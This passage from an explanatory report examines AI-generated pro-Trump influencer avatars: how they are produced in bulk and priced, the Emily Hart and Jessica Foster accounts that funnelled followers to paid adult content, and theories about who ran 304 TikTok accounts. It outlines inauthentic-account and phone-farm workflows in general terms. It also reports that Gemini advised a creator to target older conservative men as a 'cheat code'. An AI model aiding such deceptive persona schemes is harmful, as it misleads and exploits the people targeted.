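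The other figures measure different things. AFP's examples may include accounts from the rows above. The database counts posts, so one account could supply dozens of entries, and most entries in the database may be unrelated to invented influencers. The OECD's monitor records the whole wave of avatars as one incident.

The platforms can't be ranked from these figures either, because the Times followed TikTok for about three months and nobody has said how long Nelson spent searching YouTube.

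## How are such accounts made, and what do they cost?

Nobody has published a description of how the operators of the 304 TikTok accounts work. The steps below are pieced together from the posts, from what one avatar's maker told reporters, and from companies that run similar accounts for advertisers. Some operators may skip steps or use one program for several of them.

### Inventing a person

An operator first decides who the avatar will be, including her age, job, home state and politics. Before generative AI, this choice depended on which real people were available, either performers willing to play a part or, as in the 2024 network on X, women whose photographs the operators could steal. An operator can now choose an audience and then invent someone to suit it. The medical student behind "Emily Hart" had little success with generic pictures of attractive women until Google's Gemini reportedly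 suggested a conservative niche, according to ThePrint.

The next step is to create the woman's face with an image generator, which makes a picture from a written description. The same description will usually produce a different woman each time, so the software has to work from an earlier picture of her to keep her recognisable. The account's owner doesn't need a model, a photographer or a trip to the racetrack.

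The most visible errors in the pictures are in the uniforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that "Jessica Foster" wore insignia suggesting that she was a staff sergeant, a graduate of the army's Ranger school or a one-star general. In a picture with Nicolás Maduro, the captured former president of Venezuela, her uniform had her first name where her last name should have been. PolitiFact found another AI-generated soldier whose name tape was gibberish and whose "U.S." had three full stops. In other videos, the rank patch was missing or had moved from the middle of the chest to the side.

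Image generators learn how uniforms look from large numbers of pictures, without being taught what each patch means. A generated uniform can therefore look right at a glance but make no sense up close. The woman at the racetrack gives viewers less to check than a soldier does, because her sundress has no insignia to get wrong.

"Jessica Foster" gained a huge following despite these mistakes. Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that she was "genuinely floored" by how many men followed influencers who were "clearly AI", according to The Star. Her firm had invested in Doublespeed, a company that makes such influencers.

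### Giving her words and a voice

The next step is writing the scripts. This used to require someone who knew the audience and wrote good English, but a chatbot can now draft dozens of short scripts in minutes.

Some scripts contain mistakes. In a 12 April video described by PolitiFact, a female soldier tells her father that "it's almost Christmas". She asks him to tap the red plus sign on her profile and signs off with "I love you both", although she has addressed only one parent. The operator may have reused an old script or combined parts of several. "Jessica Foster" gave a speech at a "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a garbled reference to Trump's Board of Peace. Either a person or the software could have made that mistake.

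Speech software reads the script in a synthetic voice, and a second program moves the avatar's lips to match. Some video generators produce the picture and sound together. The operator doesn't need an actor who can remember lines or speak with an American accent. But an avatar's accent can change between clips if the operator doesn't keep the voice fixed. The voice may also pause in the wrong places, as it did in the script that ten women in fatigues delivered on TikTok.

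### Posting the video and making more

The finished clip needs a caption and an account. One person with a phone can manage a few accounts, but running hundreds this way once took a team. Software can now post in bulk, which can repeat a mistake, such as a typing error in a shared caption, across many accounts. PolitiFact found that some soldier videos still had a visible watermark, in one case from Veo, Google's video generator.

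At its peak, a company called Floodify ran 65,000 dummy accounts for paying clients and posted about 50,000 videos on a typical day, its founder Joe Lim said in New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026). The company once accidentally posted the same video to 7,000 accounts, and the platforms banned them all.

Operators also make variants by keeping the script and changing the woman's hair, location or job. An advertiser once had to hire another performer and film again to do this. With generated video, the operator can simply replace the blonde at the racetrack with a redhead at a basketball court. Variants can appear on separate accounts or on a single one, as with the avatar that changed six times.

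*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found people using AI in a similar way abroad. The researchers interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, mostly about the period around the 2024 elections there. Interviewees described "AIPasta", in which AI rewrites a message so that copies of it look like separate, authentic posts. The paper concluded that the main danger was efficiency rather than realism, since AI lets the same people produce more material in more languages and formats.

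The pro-Trump avatars fit that conclusion fairly well, since many were clumsy but there were a lot of them. They differed from much of what the researchers saw in India, where creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. An anonymous operator has less reason to worry about those risks.

### Doublespeed and its phones

Doublespeed is the best-documented company in this business. It was founded in 2025, is based in San Francisco and has four employees, according to *Doublespeed*, a page on the website of a16z speedrun, Andreessen Horowitz's programme for young companies. Andreessen Horowitz invested $1 million. One founder, Zuhair Lakhani, previously ran an agency that marketed apps and consumer goods. The other, Hassan Syed, worked on machine learning at Google.

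Doublespeed runs its accounts from a *phone farm*, a large set of real, centrally controlled smartphones, so that automated accounts look like separate users. The technology news site 404 Media reported in October 2025 that the company offered clients control of "thousands of social accounts". AI created the accounts and posts, and a human did the last 5 per cent of the work, the "touch up". In *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, 404 Media judged that the service clearly violated the rules of every major platform.

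A hacker soon got into the system that controlled Doublespeed's phones and told 404 Media that there were about 1,100 of them. He could see which TikTok accounts each phone was running and what tasks were waiting. 404 Media described "at least hundreds" of AI-generated accounts, which may be fewer than the thousands in the company's sales pitch. Many of the accounts promoted products without the required notice that they were advertising. The reporter saw accounts promote language-learning apps, dating apps, a Bible app, supplements and a massager, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Doublespeed Hack Reveals What Its AI-Generated Accounts Are Promoting*.

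404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that in April 2026 a hacker again got into one of the company's systems and tried to make its accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist". The break-ins suggest a risk for such a business, since anyone who takes over the central system may be able to post from every account.

Doublespeed's accounts still needed human input in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, which draws on a New York Magazine profile of Lakhani, so the headline of IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* overstates the automation. Doublespeed said that about 6,000 companies were on its waiting list, but only the company can check that figure.

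### The political work it says it refused

Lakhani told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had asked Doublespeed to do political work, and that the company had declined because of "a moral compass thing". He said many other companies were accepting such contracts, which he called "honestly bigger and very tempting", according to The Star.

None of the products that 404 Media listed is political, which is consistent with what he said. But the list covers only accounts that one reporter had seen, so it may leave out some clients. No published evidence connects Doublespeed to the pro-Trump avatars.

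The published article does not name any of the companies that Lakhani said were accepting political contracts. His claim also makes his own company look principled in a large and growing market. Some separate evidence of demand comes from Lim, who told New York Magazine that the team of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, had asked Floodify for videos of AI-generated influencers attacking Zohran Mamdani during the 2025 mayoral race. The job fell through because a consultant working with the campaign stopped answering Lim's emails. Frank Carone, Adams's former chief of staff, said that he knew nothing about it "but I would have encouraged it".

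Lane Brown, who wrote the magazine article, repeated the story in Crooked Media's *Is Social Media Hype Even Real?*, but he had heard it from Lim, so his retelling is not independent confirmation. If Lim is right, a campaign team wanted to buy AI-generated political influencers, but his story does not show that any company supplied them.

### The price of a post

Lakhani told the Times that each post with a pro-Trump avatar probably costs about $1 to $3 to generate. He knows the industry, but he did not make these posts, and his company benefits if customers think AI influencers are cheap.

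Doublespeed's plans cost between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to Wilkins's *AI “Phone Farm” Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*. The most expensive plan allows up to 3,000 posts, according to Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale*, so a client would pay $2.50 per post if it used the full allowance and $5 if it used half.

The $2.50 falls within Lakhani's range, but both figures come from the same company. His estimate is for generating a post, while the subscription also has to pay for phones, accounts and staff, unless investors are covering part of the bill. Neither figure isolates the cost of the video software. A "post" may also be a TikTok slideshow of still pictures, which is presumably cheaper to make than a video.

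Doublespeed also advertises that one person can now match the output of 30 creators who together cost $40,000, for a tenth of the money, according to a16z speedrun. That would be about $4,000, which is between the prices of its cheapest and most expensive plans. The saving can't be checked because the advertisement doesn't include how many posts the team made or over what period. If the $40,000 was a month's pay, each creator earned only about $1,300, so they were either part-time or badly paid.

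Avatars also appear cheap compared with real people. The progressive group that the Times investigated paid its creators up to $30 per post, at least ten times Lakhani's estimate. Established influencers cost far more. One interviewee in a Columbia Journalism Review report on public messaging in New York said that $50,000 pays for ten of them, or $5,000 each. But that price includes an existing audience, which a new avatar lacks.

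### An illustration: 304 accounts

If each of the 304 accounts had posted 37 videos, as the account with the changing avatar did, the total of 11,248 videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000 at Lakhani's prices. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what anyone spent.

The number 37 comes from a single account, and the published article gives no average for the rest. The total changes a lot with other assumptions:

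| Videos per account | Total videos | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,040 | $3,040 | $9,120 |
| 37 | 11,248 | $11,248 | $33,744 |
| 100 | 30,400 | $30,400 | $91,200 |

Doublespeed's most expensive plan would give a similar figure for the middle row. Four months would cost $30,000 and allow up to 12,000 posts. That is not many videos for this business, as Floodify claimed to put out more than four times as many on a typical day.

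The true cost could be lower than the figure in the middle row. Some of the 304 accounts may have only reposted other people's clips, which costs almost nothing, and one operator could use the same video on several accounts.

Several other costs could raise the total. The operator needs accounts and has to replace any that a platform removes. Phones could cost as much as the videos. If every account had its own phone, at an assumed price of $100 each, they would add $30,400. If only one video attempt in three was good enough to post, and Lakhani's figure covers a single attempt, the video bill would triple.

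Labour could be the largest cost. Emily Hart's maker said he spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on her, according to NDTV. At half an hour a day each, 304 accounts would need 152 hours of work a day, or 19 people working eight-hour shifts. Bulk software would reduce this greatly, and accounts that posted only every two days would need less attention than she did.

### The price of an audience

Operators pay for posts to get viewers, so their costs can be compared with those of *clipping*, in which companies pay people to post short pieces of a song, speech or programme from ordinary-looking accounts. New York Magazine reports that clipping costs clients about $1 per thousand views. An official TikTok advertisement can cost ten times as much, and a television spot $30 or more per thousand viewers.

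At $1 to $3 per post, an avatar's clip would need 1,000 to 3,000 views to match clipping's price per view. The most popular avatar posts passed 500,000 views, at which point a clip would cost less than a cent per thousand views. Lakhani has said that one client got 4.7 million views in under a month from 15 accounts, according to Ynetnews, or more than 300,000 per account on average. He presumably chose a successful client as his example.

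An operator also pays for the clips that nobody watches. If one of the 11,248 videos got 500,000 views and the rest got none, the cost would be about $22 to $67 per thousand views, before spending on phones or staff. Much of that range is above the price of a television spot. To match the cost per view of clipping, the videos would need between 11 million and 34 million views in total.

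## What do the accounts with a known story reveal about money?

Reporters have worked out how two of the pro-Trump avatars made money. Both were blonde women on Instagram, a nurse called "Emily Hart" and a soldier called "Jessica Foster". The man behind Emily Hart has described how he ran her account. Jessica Foster's operator is still unknown, but reporters followed a link from her profile to a page where fans could pay.

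### Emily Hart

Emily Hart's creator calls himself "Sam" because he fears the story could damage his medical career and his chances of emigrating. WIRED published his account in April 2026, and he also spoke at length in KQED's podcast *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. He was 22, in his final year of medical school in northern India, and wanted money for travel and a possible move to the United States. He said a part-time job of four hours a day would have paid about $100 a month. He had already tried fitness coaching, selling study notes and making AI clips for YouTube.

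Then he came across an AI-generated blonde in the military on Instagram who posted pictures with Trump and had a huge audience. He decided to make someone like her. Sam does not name her in the podcast, but she sounds like Jessica Foster, whose account was at most two months old when he began posting in January. One of the two avatars may therefore be an imitation of the other.

Sam's first AI influencer was an Indian woman. She looked fake, and he concluded that Indian men would not spend money on her the way Americans would, because Americans are used to tipping. He switched to an American woman and got her name from Google's Gemini, along with advice to give her a personality as well as a pretty face. The new character was a nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City. Sam told KQED that the first four or five messages she received came from Trump supporters in their 60s and 70s.

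He asked Gemini how to do better than generic pictures of attractive women. Gemini replied that such a model would be "competing with a million other models", according to Latin Times. It listed several ways to stand out before settling on the conservative niche, which it called a "cheat code", Moneywise reports. Its reason was that conservatives, especially older American men, often have more disposable income and are more loyal.

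These quotations come from a transcript that Sam gave WIRED. According to ThePrint, a Gemini spokesperson replied that the chatbot is designed to give neutral answers that favour no political viewpoint. The spokesperson did not dispute the transcript in the quoted reply. Advising someone on which customers spend most is also not quite the same as favouring those customers' politics. Sam had already seen a blonde succeed by posing with Trump, so Gemini may only have confirmed a plan he had half formed.

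Emily Hart's posts showed her drinking beer, ice fishing in a bikini and firing a rifle at a range. One caption read, "Christ is king, abortion is murder, and all illegals must be deported." Her red MAGA cap appealed to the audience and covered her hair, which the image generator often got wrong. Sunglasses hid her eyes for the same reason, even indoors and at night. Sam mostly avoided video because she looked less convincing in it.

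Sam told KQED that her account took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000, which agrees with WIRED's report of more than 10,000 within a month. One of his most effective tricks, which had nothing to do with politics, was to make clips of four to six seconds in which a picture of her in a swimsuit appeared for a fraction of a second. Viewers replayed the clips to catch the picture, and Sam believed that Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality. These clips got between 10,000 and 50,000 views, compared with 200 or 300 for his ordinary ones.

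### What Sam earned

Sam made no money on Instagram. He sent followers to Fanvue, a subscription site for adult content that accepts AI-generated models. There he sold explicit pictures he made with Grok, a chatbot built into X. Fans also tipped him $10 or $20, sometimes just for a reply to a message. He also sold T-shirts, one of which read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats".

Sam told WIRED that all this brought in a "few thousand dollars a month". If that means $3,000, and he worked an hour a day, he earned about $100 an hour, roughly a hundred times what he said students could earn in a part-time job. Much of the work in such a business is answering fans, and he avoided most of it. He ignored the 100 to 300 messages he got on Instagram each day and let a Fanvue tool draft replies to paying fans.

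The income figure comes from Sam, and neither ThePrint nor KQED mentions any payment records, but it is plausible. In 2024, 404 Media found another AI-generated model charging $5 a month on Fanvue. At that price, 400 subscribers, or about 3 or 4 per cent of Emily Hart's Instagram followers, would bring in $2,000 a month before the site took its share. A hundred tips of $20 would bring in another $2,000. ThePrint quotes a sceptic on X who objected that the account had only 3,800 followers and that its posts barely got a few hundred likes. But Instagram had removed the original account two months earlier, so the sceptic may have been looking at a different one.

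The bigger problem with a monthly figure is that it applies to so few months. Sam started in January, and Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity. The Facebook page was still up in April, but by then he had lost his enthusiasm. Paying fans sent him sexual videos of themselves, and others confided in Emily Hart about unhappy marriages and deaths in the family. EJ Dickson, who wrote the WIRED article, told KQED that Sam found it easier to deceive an imagined crowd than individuals with real problems.

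Sam says he told paying customers that Emily Hart was artificial. Two or three replied that they had suspected it but would support her anyway because she supported Trump. Dickson thinks most of these men did not care whether she was real. A few remembered messages are weak evidence for that, but they do show that a sale did not always depend on fooling the buyer. The false identity had already attracted these men on Instagram, where nothing disclosed that she was AI-generated.

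### The liberal version

Sam also created a liberal persona, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies with a coffee cup in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. The account flopped. People recognised her as AI, called her "slop" and mostly did not comment. Sam concluded that Trump's supporters were "super dumb" and that liberals had more common sense.

His test can't support that conclusion. He tried only one liberal persona, and Dickson told KQED that it was less fully developed than Emily Hart. The photos weren't comparable either, since one persona posed with coffee and the other in a bikini with a rifle. Dickson also suspected that Sam's conservative audience was less familiar with technology. Another explanation Dickson offered, which doesn't require a difference in intelligence, is that the MAGA movement has a much stronger visual style online, so viewers can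 recognize a stranger's politics from a hat and a flag.

### Jessica Foster

Reported start dates for Jessica Foster's account range from 27 November to 14 December 2025. *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of* (Diaz, 2026), a Fast Company article, gives the later date. The earlier date is more convincing because The Daily Beast and a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer both quote the caption of a first post from November, a request for straight men who liked "a American army girl" to respond.

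Reports of Jessica Foster's follower count differ slightly, probably because reporters looked on different days. Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* gives nearly a million after about three months, Diaz gives a million, and the Post gives more than a million after four months. If she reached a million by 11 March, when Fast Company published its article, she had gained an average of 9,600 to 11,500 followers a day, depending on the start date. None of these reports estimates how many were bots. Reports of her likes differ more. The Daily Beast reported hundreds of thousands on each fake photo, while NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* reported more than 30,000 on some.

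Her pictures followed the news. In them, she took part in an invasion of Greenland, told Volodymyr Zelensky to wear a suit next time and received red roses from Trump in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day. She also appeared at the Super Bowl, where the background showed the Kansas City Chiefs playing, although they had missed the playoffs.

She became more widely known when sports media in Spain and Latin America reported on a fake picture of her with Trump and Lionel Messi at a White House reception for Messi's club, Inter Miami. Diaz found her through that coverage. Military veterans and users of Free Republic, a conservative forum, had already noticed that her name tape had her first name on it. Two days after the Fast Company article, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, also reported on her account. The Post covered it later in March, and an Army spokeswoman told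 the paper that officials could find no record of her.

The operator did not answer the Post's questions, but after the Post sent them, a new picture appeared of the AI-generated soldier on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed* reports that Instagram then removed the account for breaking its rules, which Meta confirmed. The account was gone by 22 March, when La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026) came out.

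NDTV reports that other accounts soon appeared with the same AI-generated images. The original operator may have been starting again, or strangers may have copied images that had already attracted an audience. An operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to complain about the copying.

### The woman on OnlyFans

Jessica Foster's Instagram profile led to a page specialising in pictures of feet on OnlyFans, the largest subscription site for adult content. Subscribing was free, and the money came from tips. Diaz found that these could exceed $100 on a single post, which The Daily Beast overstated as "hundreds of dollars per post".

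OnlyFans requires a verified person behind every account, and reports differ on whether this account had one. An OnlyFans spokesperson told Indicator that the page belonged to a creator who had proved her identity (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026, *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*). Silverman subscribed and saw pictures that seemed to show a real woman with her face hidden. Later that month, OnlyFans told the Post that it had removed the page for breaking its rules. NDTV took this to mean that the creator had never been verified.

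The two statements are compatible if a real woman passed the identity check and OnlyFans later objected to the invented soldier used to advertise her. Nobody has reported who the woman was, or whether she ran the Instagram account, worked for its operator or had any say in its political content. After OnlyFans removed the account, the operator moved to Fanvue, which labels AI content as "generated or enhanced". The new page had more than 10,000 likes within days.

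### Indicator's accounts

Jessica Foster's account was one of ten that Silverman and Mantzarlis reported in March 2026, which together had nearly 3 million followers. Hers had about a third of those followers, and the other nine averaged a little over 200,000 each. The nine included "copgirlpiper" and "copgirlmira", AI-generated avatars presented as police officers, who appeared in fake photographs with Trump, Will Ferrell and Leonardo DiCaprio. None of the ten accounts disclosed that its avatar was AI-generated.

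Two weeks earlier, Indicator had described half a dozen similar accounts with about a million followers in total. All but one had a profile on Fanvue. The best known, "ayannasoblack", posted pictures of herself in a gym with the wrestler John Cena. The pictures had no political message and received more than 3.2 million likes, far more than any figure reported for Jessica Foster.

### From a political post to a sale

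In all these cases the operator gave away the posts and charged for something else. A picture of a soldier with Trump attracts comments and replays, and the platform shows it to more people. Some of them open her profile and follow a link there, and a few of those pay for pictures, tip or buy a shirt. Marketers call this a sales funnel because most people drop out at each step.

An account can make money even if very few of its followers pay. Ten people tipping $10 each would produce the $100 that Diaz mentions, and ten people is one in every 100,000 of Jessica Foster's followers. Any income from private messages would be extra. Since a post costs almost nothing to make, an operator can profit even if nearly everyone in the audience is bored, amused or hostile.

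AI-generated models were sending Instagram followers to paid content on Fanvue before the political avatars appeared. In 2024, 404 Media described one called "Adrianna Avellino", who had 94,000 Instagram followers and the usual link to Fanvue. Many of her videos were stolen from real women, with her face placed over theirs. Later operators kept the same business model but used political content to attract followers.

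The Instagram avatar whose profile led to expensive MAGA-themed artwork used the same funnel without pornography. Silverman and Mantzarlis note that Meta has a programme that pays creators according to engagement, so an operator may not need to sell anything. No report says whether any of the avatars earned money that way.

### Why someone indifferent to politics posts about it

Sam did not share Emily Hart's views. He and his friends used to joke about Trump's supporters, and he wondered how anyone could back the president. But he studied the movement's ideas and how its members talked online, then posted every day against immigration, abortion and gun control. He found that more divisive captions got more responses.

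Partisan posts also drew responses from people who hated them. Sam called his method "rage bait" and told WIRED that criticism from liberals made his posts more visible. A photo of a pretty woman with a cup of coffee, without a political message, gives people no reason to argue. Comments from both admirers and opponents could help the Emily Hart account, although only the admirers were likely to become customers.

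Thousands of invented models offer the same pictures, but this avatar was also presented as sharing her customers' views on immigration. Dickson thought the men enjoyed having their opinions confirmed more than anything else. Sam Gregory, who runs the video-advocacy group Witness, made a related point about Jessica Foster, telling the Post that the internet is full of beautiful women, real and artificial, but few of them appear beside the president during a war. Account owners can also take new scenes from the news every day for free.

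The formula also works for other countries. The Post, citing the BBC, noted that during the war with Iran, hundreds of AI-generated videos showed Iranian women as soldiers and pilots cheering for their own side, although Iran bars women from combat. The formula doesn't require AI-generated faces either. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a video business in which paid actors read AI-written scripts, producing nearly identical attacks on Democrats that reached millions of viewers.

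An avatar's slogans are therefore poor evidence of her operator's beliefs, since the operator may only have copied what had worked before. The slogans could affect viewers in the same way regardless of what the operator intended.

### Why the other accounts may be different

Some of the hundreds of unexplained accounts were probably also run for money, since the incentives that attracted Sam were available to anyone with a phone. But these two cases may not be typical. Reporters did not find them by sampling avatar accounts at random, and the ways they came to light made commercial cases more likely to be found.

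Sam is known because he agreed to talk. He had broken with the project, had a pseudonym to protect him and could present the work as a student's side job. A contractor working for a campaign or a foreign government would have much more to lose by giving an interview. Jessica Foster attracted reporters because the account had an enormous following and showed her posing with some of the most famous people in the world, while most avatars on TikTok only praised Trump to the camera.

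These cases were also easier to explain because the accounts made money openly. Anyone can see a link to Fanvue, and a reporter can identify a motive from it within minutes. But if a client pays an operator to post, the payment doesn't show on the profile. A search for avatars with something to sell therefore can't show how many others are run for a client.

Unlike the TikTok accounts, the known cases ran on Instagram and used sex to sell. Sam also built up one character by hand, while the linked clusters on TikTok look more like bulk production. Those clusters could still be a business, perhaps one that sells accounts once they have followers, but Sam's story doesn't explain how that would work.

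Jessica Foster's operator sold foot pictures to make money, but may also have wanted to promote Trump. Joan Donovan, who warned that money-making accounts could later spread propaganda, told the Post, "We don't even know if selling feet pics is Jessica Foster's final form." Instagram removed the account before that became clear.

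## Who ran the accounts?

By early December 2026, a month after the election, nobody had publicly identified the people or company behind the 304 TikTok accounts, or even named a country. TikTok has said what kind of people it believes ran them.

Experts the Times consulted thought the accounts might come from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else, The Star reports. TikTok blamed spammers. An American campaign is another obvious possibility, since the accounts praised one party's leader in an election year. The Times described several clusters of accounts, so more than one explanation may be right. For example, a student might have run one cluster and a paid contractor another.

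### TikTok's review

TikTok told the Times that it had reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers were using the accounts to attract engagement, which it called "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media".

This is the only published conclusion from anyone who could see the accounts' private records. A platform such as TikTok can usually tell which devices and internet addresses an account logs in from, and whether the same phone runs other accounts. Outsiders such as the Times have only the videos, captions and follower lists, so they could not tell if dozens of the accounts had logged in from one office.

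But TikTok published no data and did not say how many operators it had found, where they were, or what it would have counted as a sign of a covert operation. Other companies disclose at least a little. In a bulletin covering the second quarter of 2026, Google (2026) reported closing 49 YouTube channels that it linked to India and that posted content in Punjabi supporting an Indian political party. An entry like that gives other researchers a specific claim to check, though it doesn't prove the attribution.

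TikTok's *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024) introduced a transparency report on the covert influence operations the company removes. Accounts that TikTok gives the less alarming label of spam would presumably not appear in that report, so the company would disclose less about them.

TikTok also had an interest in finding that the accounts were spam. Spam is a routine nuisance, but a secret political operation on the platform, months before an election and just after its US business had changed hands, would have been a scandal. That interest is a good reason to want the data, but it isn't evidence that the finding is wrong. TikTok had already come under suspicion during the change of ownership, when views of posts about Trump, Jeffrey Epstein and the immigration agency ICE fell almost to zero. Eight academics compared more than 100,000 videos and found that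 an outage seemed to have hit every kind of post, including recipes, according to Michigan Public (2026). They could test that suspicion because they had figures on views, but nobody outside TikTok can check the finding about the accounts against login records.

Even complete login records might not show who paid for the posts. A contractor working for a client and a spammer working for himself could both use the same software and a room full of phones, and the client would pay through a bank, not through TikTok. The review is therefore better evidence that the accounts weren't run by a foreign network TikTok already knew how to recognise than that no client was paying for them.

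### Spammers working for themselves

Much of what the Times saw fits TikTok's explanation. The accounts asked for follows, some posted about sport and entertainment as well as Trump, and a few sold products. Daniel Schiff of Purdue similarly thought that many avatars in the wider wave used politics "as a means rather than an end". The Star reports that he also expected AI-generated political messaging to increase as the election approached, and "financial profit" to be the main reason for creating synthetic influencers.

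Schiff said only "many", and neither he nor AFP estimated a share. For most of the 304 accounts, there is no evidence that the posts led to income. Reporters found such evidence for Emily Hart and Jessica Foster, but Hsu does not say how many of the TikTok accounts had anything to sell.

Investigators got further in a similar case in Britain, where they found some of the makers. In May 2026, the BBC traced AI-generated anti-immigration videos to operators in Sri Lanka and other countries, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026). The BBC found that someone in Sri Lanka was managing a page called "Great British People" that claimed to be in Yorkshire. The videos included invented scenes of Sharia law in Parliament. Some makers acknowledged that they wanted engagement and advertising revenue.

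The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed another maker, a devout Muslim in Pakistan who posted Islamophobic AI videos for British audiences. He said he earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page, and he ran other accounts that shared verses from the Quran.

These cases make the spam explanation plausible, but they can't prove that it applies to the TikTok accounts. Running Facebook pages aimed at Britain is a different business, and the people who made those pages, like Emily Hart's creator, are known partly because they were willing to talk.

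A spammer with no politics may stay on one side because that is what gets a response, which could explain why neither the Times nor its researchers found similar left-leaning networks. Tani describes a bearded YouTube host called "Felmon" who attacked Trump until fewer of his videos took off. A few weeks after that channel went quiet, he appeared on a pro-Trump channel, complaining about Democrats.

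### A content farm with a client

A hired account farm would leave most of the same traces as a spammer, including shared scripts, repeated faces and bulk posting. A contract, a record of payment or testimony from a former employee would be decisive, but none has emerged. A group of accounts that changed subject together when one job ended and another began would be weaker evidence.

Some evidence of that pattern exists elsewhere on TikTok. dotNex's *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026) describes about 110 accounts that posed as American soldiers. They had published 52,138 posts, about 474 each, with an average of only 74 views per post. About 30 per cent of the accounts that posed as female soldiers later switched to selling products in English and Spanish. dotNex, which sells software for detecting influence operations, thinks someone may have built up accounts like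 these and sold or leased them to a series of clients.

If the same thing happened among the 304 accounts, it could explain why some both praised Trump and advertised hair removal cream. But a spammer trying several ways to make money would post much the same mix, and dotNex does not say whether its accounts overlap with the Times's.

Tani's investigation of anti-Democrat YouTube channels shows the risk of guessing who commissioned such content. People close to Gavin Newsom privately suspected a foreign power, and Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, at first suspected a political organisation. The investigation instead led to Virelox, a business specialising in viral videos that was founded by Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate. Virelox told Semafor that it did not work for campaigns, political action committees or paid clients.

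The investigators made the connection partly through shared music and stock phrases, but their best evidence came from people. One of the real actors used by the channels told Semafor that he was paid to make the videos but did not know by whom. He said he was hired through a broker called "Casgains", which is also the name of another of Chan's businesses. The reporters also found a public online dashboard that tracked the channels and labelled them "anti-Dem". The TikTok accounts used AI avatars, so there were no actors for reporters to question about who ran them.

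Chan's motive also remained in dispute after he was identified. After YouTube closed 20 channels for spam, he presented himself as an ideological opponent of "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). He may have believed in the message all along, or he may have found a political motive easier to defend than earning advertising revenue.

Businesses can also sell influence. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network promoting the chipmaker Nvidia to an Israeli influence operation that had supposedly gone out of business. Nothing published connects that operation to the pro-Trump avatars.

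### A foreign government

The strongest evidence of a state-backed operation would be a technical link to a network investigators already knew, or records showing who gave the instructions. Companies and officials did find evidence of foreign operations in 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that secretly campaigned against new data centres in the United States. The network used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could examine the accounts behind it, which gave the company an advantage over outside researchers. In October, US intelligence blamed Russia for deepfakes of celebrities attacking Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

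Nobody has published a comparable finding about the 304 accounts. This is some evidence against a foreign government having run them, since investigators were looking for such operations and named others. Only TikTok has said that it checked these accounts and found nothing, and the evidence would be stronger if other investigators had said the same.

dotNex's report on the AI soldiers comes closest to identifying who ran the accounts. It calls the operation foreign and probably linked to China, but its evidence points to several countries. Some accounts had posted an Indonesian-language report of a volcanic eruption in Java with US Army hashtags. Others had TikTok labels in Chinese, and one linked to a Chinese service for making AI characters. The videos of crying women in uniform resembled ones that investigators had earlier attributed to Iran.

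This evidence makes China a reasonable guess, but not much more. Operators anywhere can use a Chinese program or rent accounts from a Chinese seller. A page title may also appear in Chinese because of the settings on the computer that opened the page. dotNex argues that only a single automated system could have put the same Indonesian text on unrelated accounts, but operators who copy one another's captions could have copied that text too. dotNex also thinks the videos aimed to make Americans more accepting of the war, which would be an odd goal for Iran. It does not claim to have confirmed that a state was responsible, and it says parts of the campaign may have used accounts for hire.

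### An American campaign

Zach Parkinson, the Republican National Committee's communications director, told the Times that the committee is not involved in the accounts. He said Republican campaigns should use every tool they could, including AI, but that AI would not replace a winning message or a great candidate, and that authenticity still mattered most.

No published evidence contradicts him. But he spoke for the national committee, and his statement does not rule out a candidate, a state party, an outside group or a rich supporter acting alone.

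American campaigns buy large numbers of near-identical posts, but the documented cases involve real people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a Times report, found at least 87 people registered with the company SideShift who had posted for one of three Democratic campaigns. One of them, who lives in Kansas City, complained in a video about the cost of living "here in Michigan". On the Republican side, a Kentucky newspaper described an apparently coordinated network of influencers promoting a Senate candidate. None of the influencers acknowledged being paid.

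Reporters found some of these payments in campaign finance filings. The woman from Kansas City received $1,320 for her work for Tom Steyer, who was running for governor of California. That payment was visible because California requires campaigns to report what their contractors pay subcontractors. Congressional campaigns don't have to, so if one paid a consultant who then paid a video company, its filing would show only the consultant. No payment for the avatars has become public, but one made this way would not appear in the filings.

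The posts are slightly better evidence of who ran the accounts. SideShift's creators promoted particular candidates or talked about the cost of living in a state with a close race. Most of the avatars' quoted lines were greetings to Trump supporters in general, and Trump was not on the ballot. A campaign might still pay for such posts to keep its supporters enthusiastic, but they would be an inefficient way to win a particular seat.

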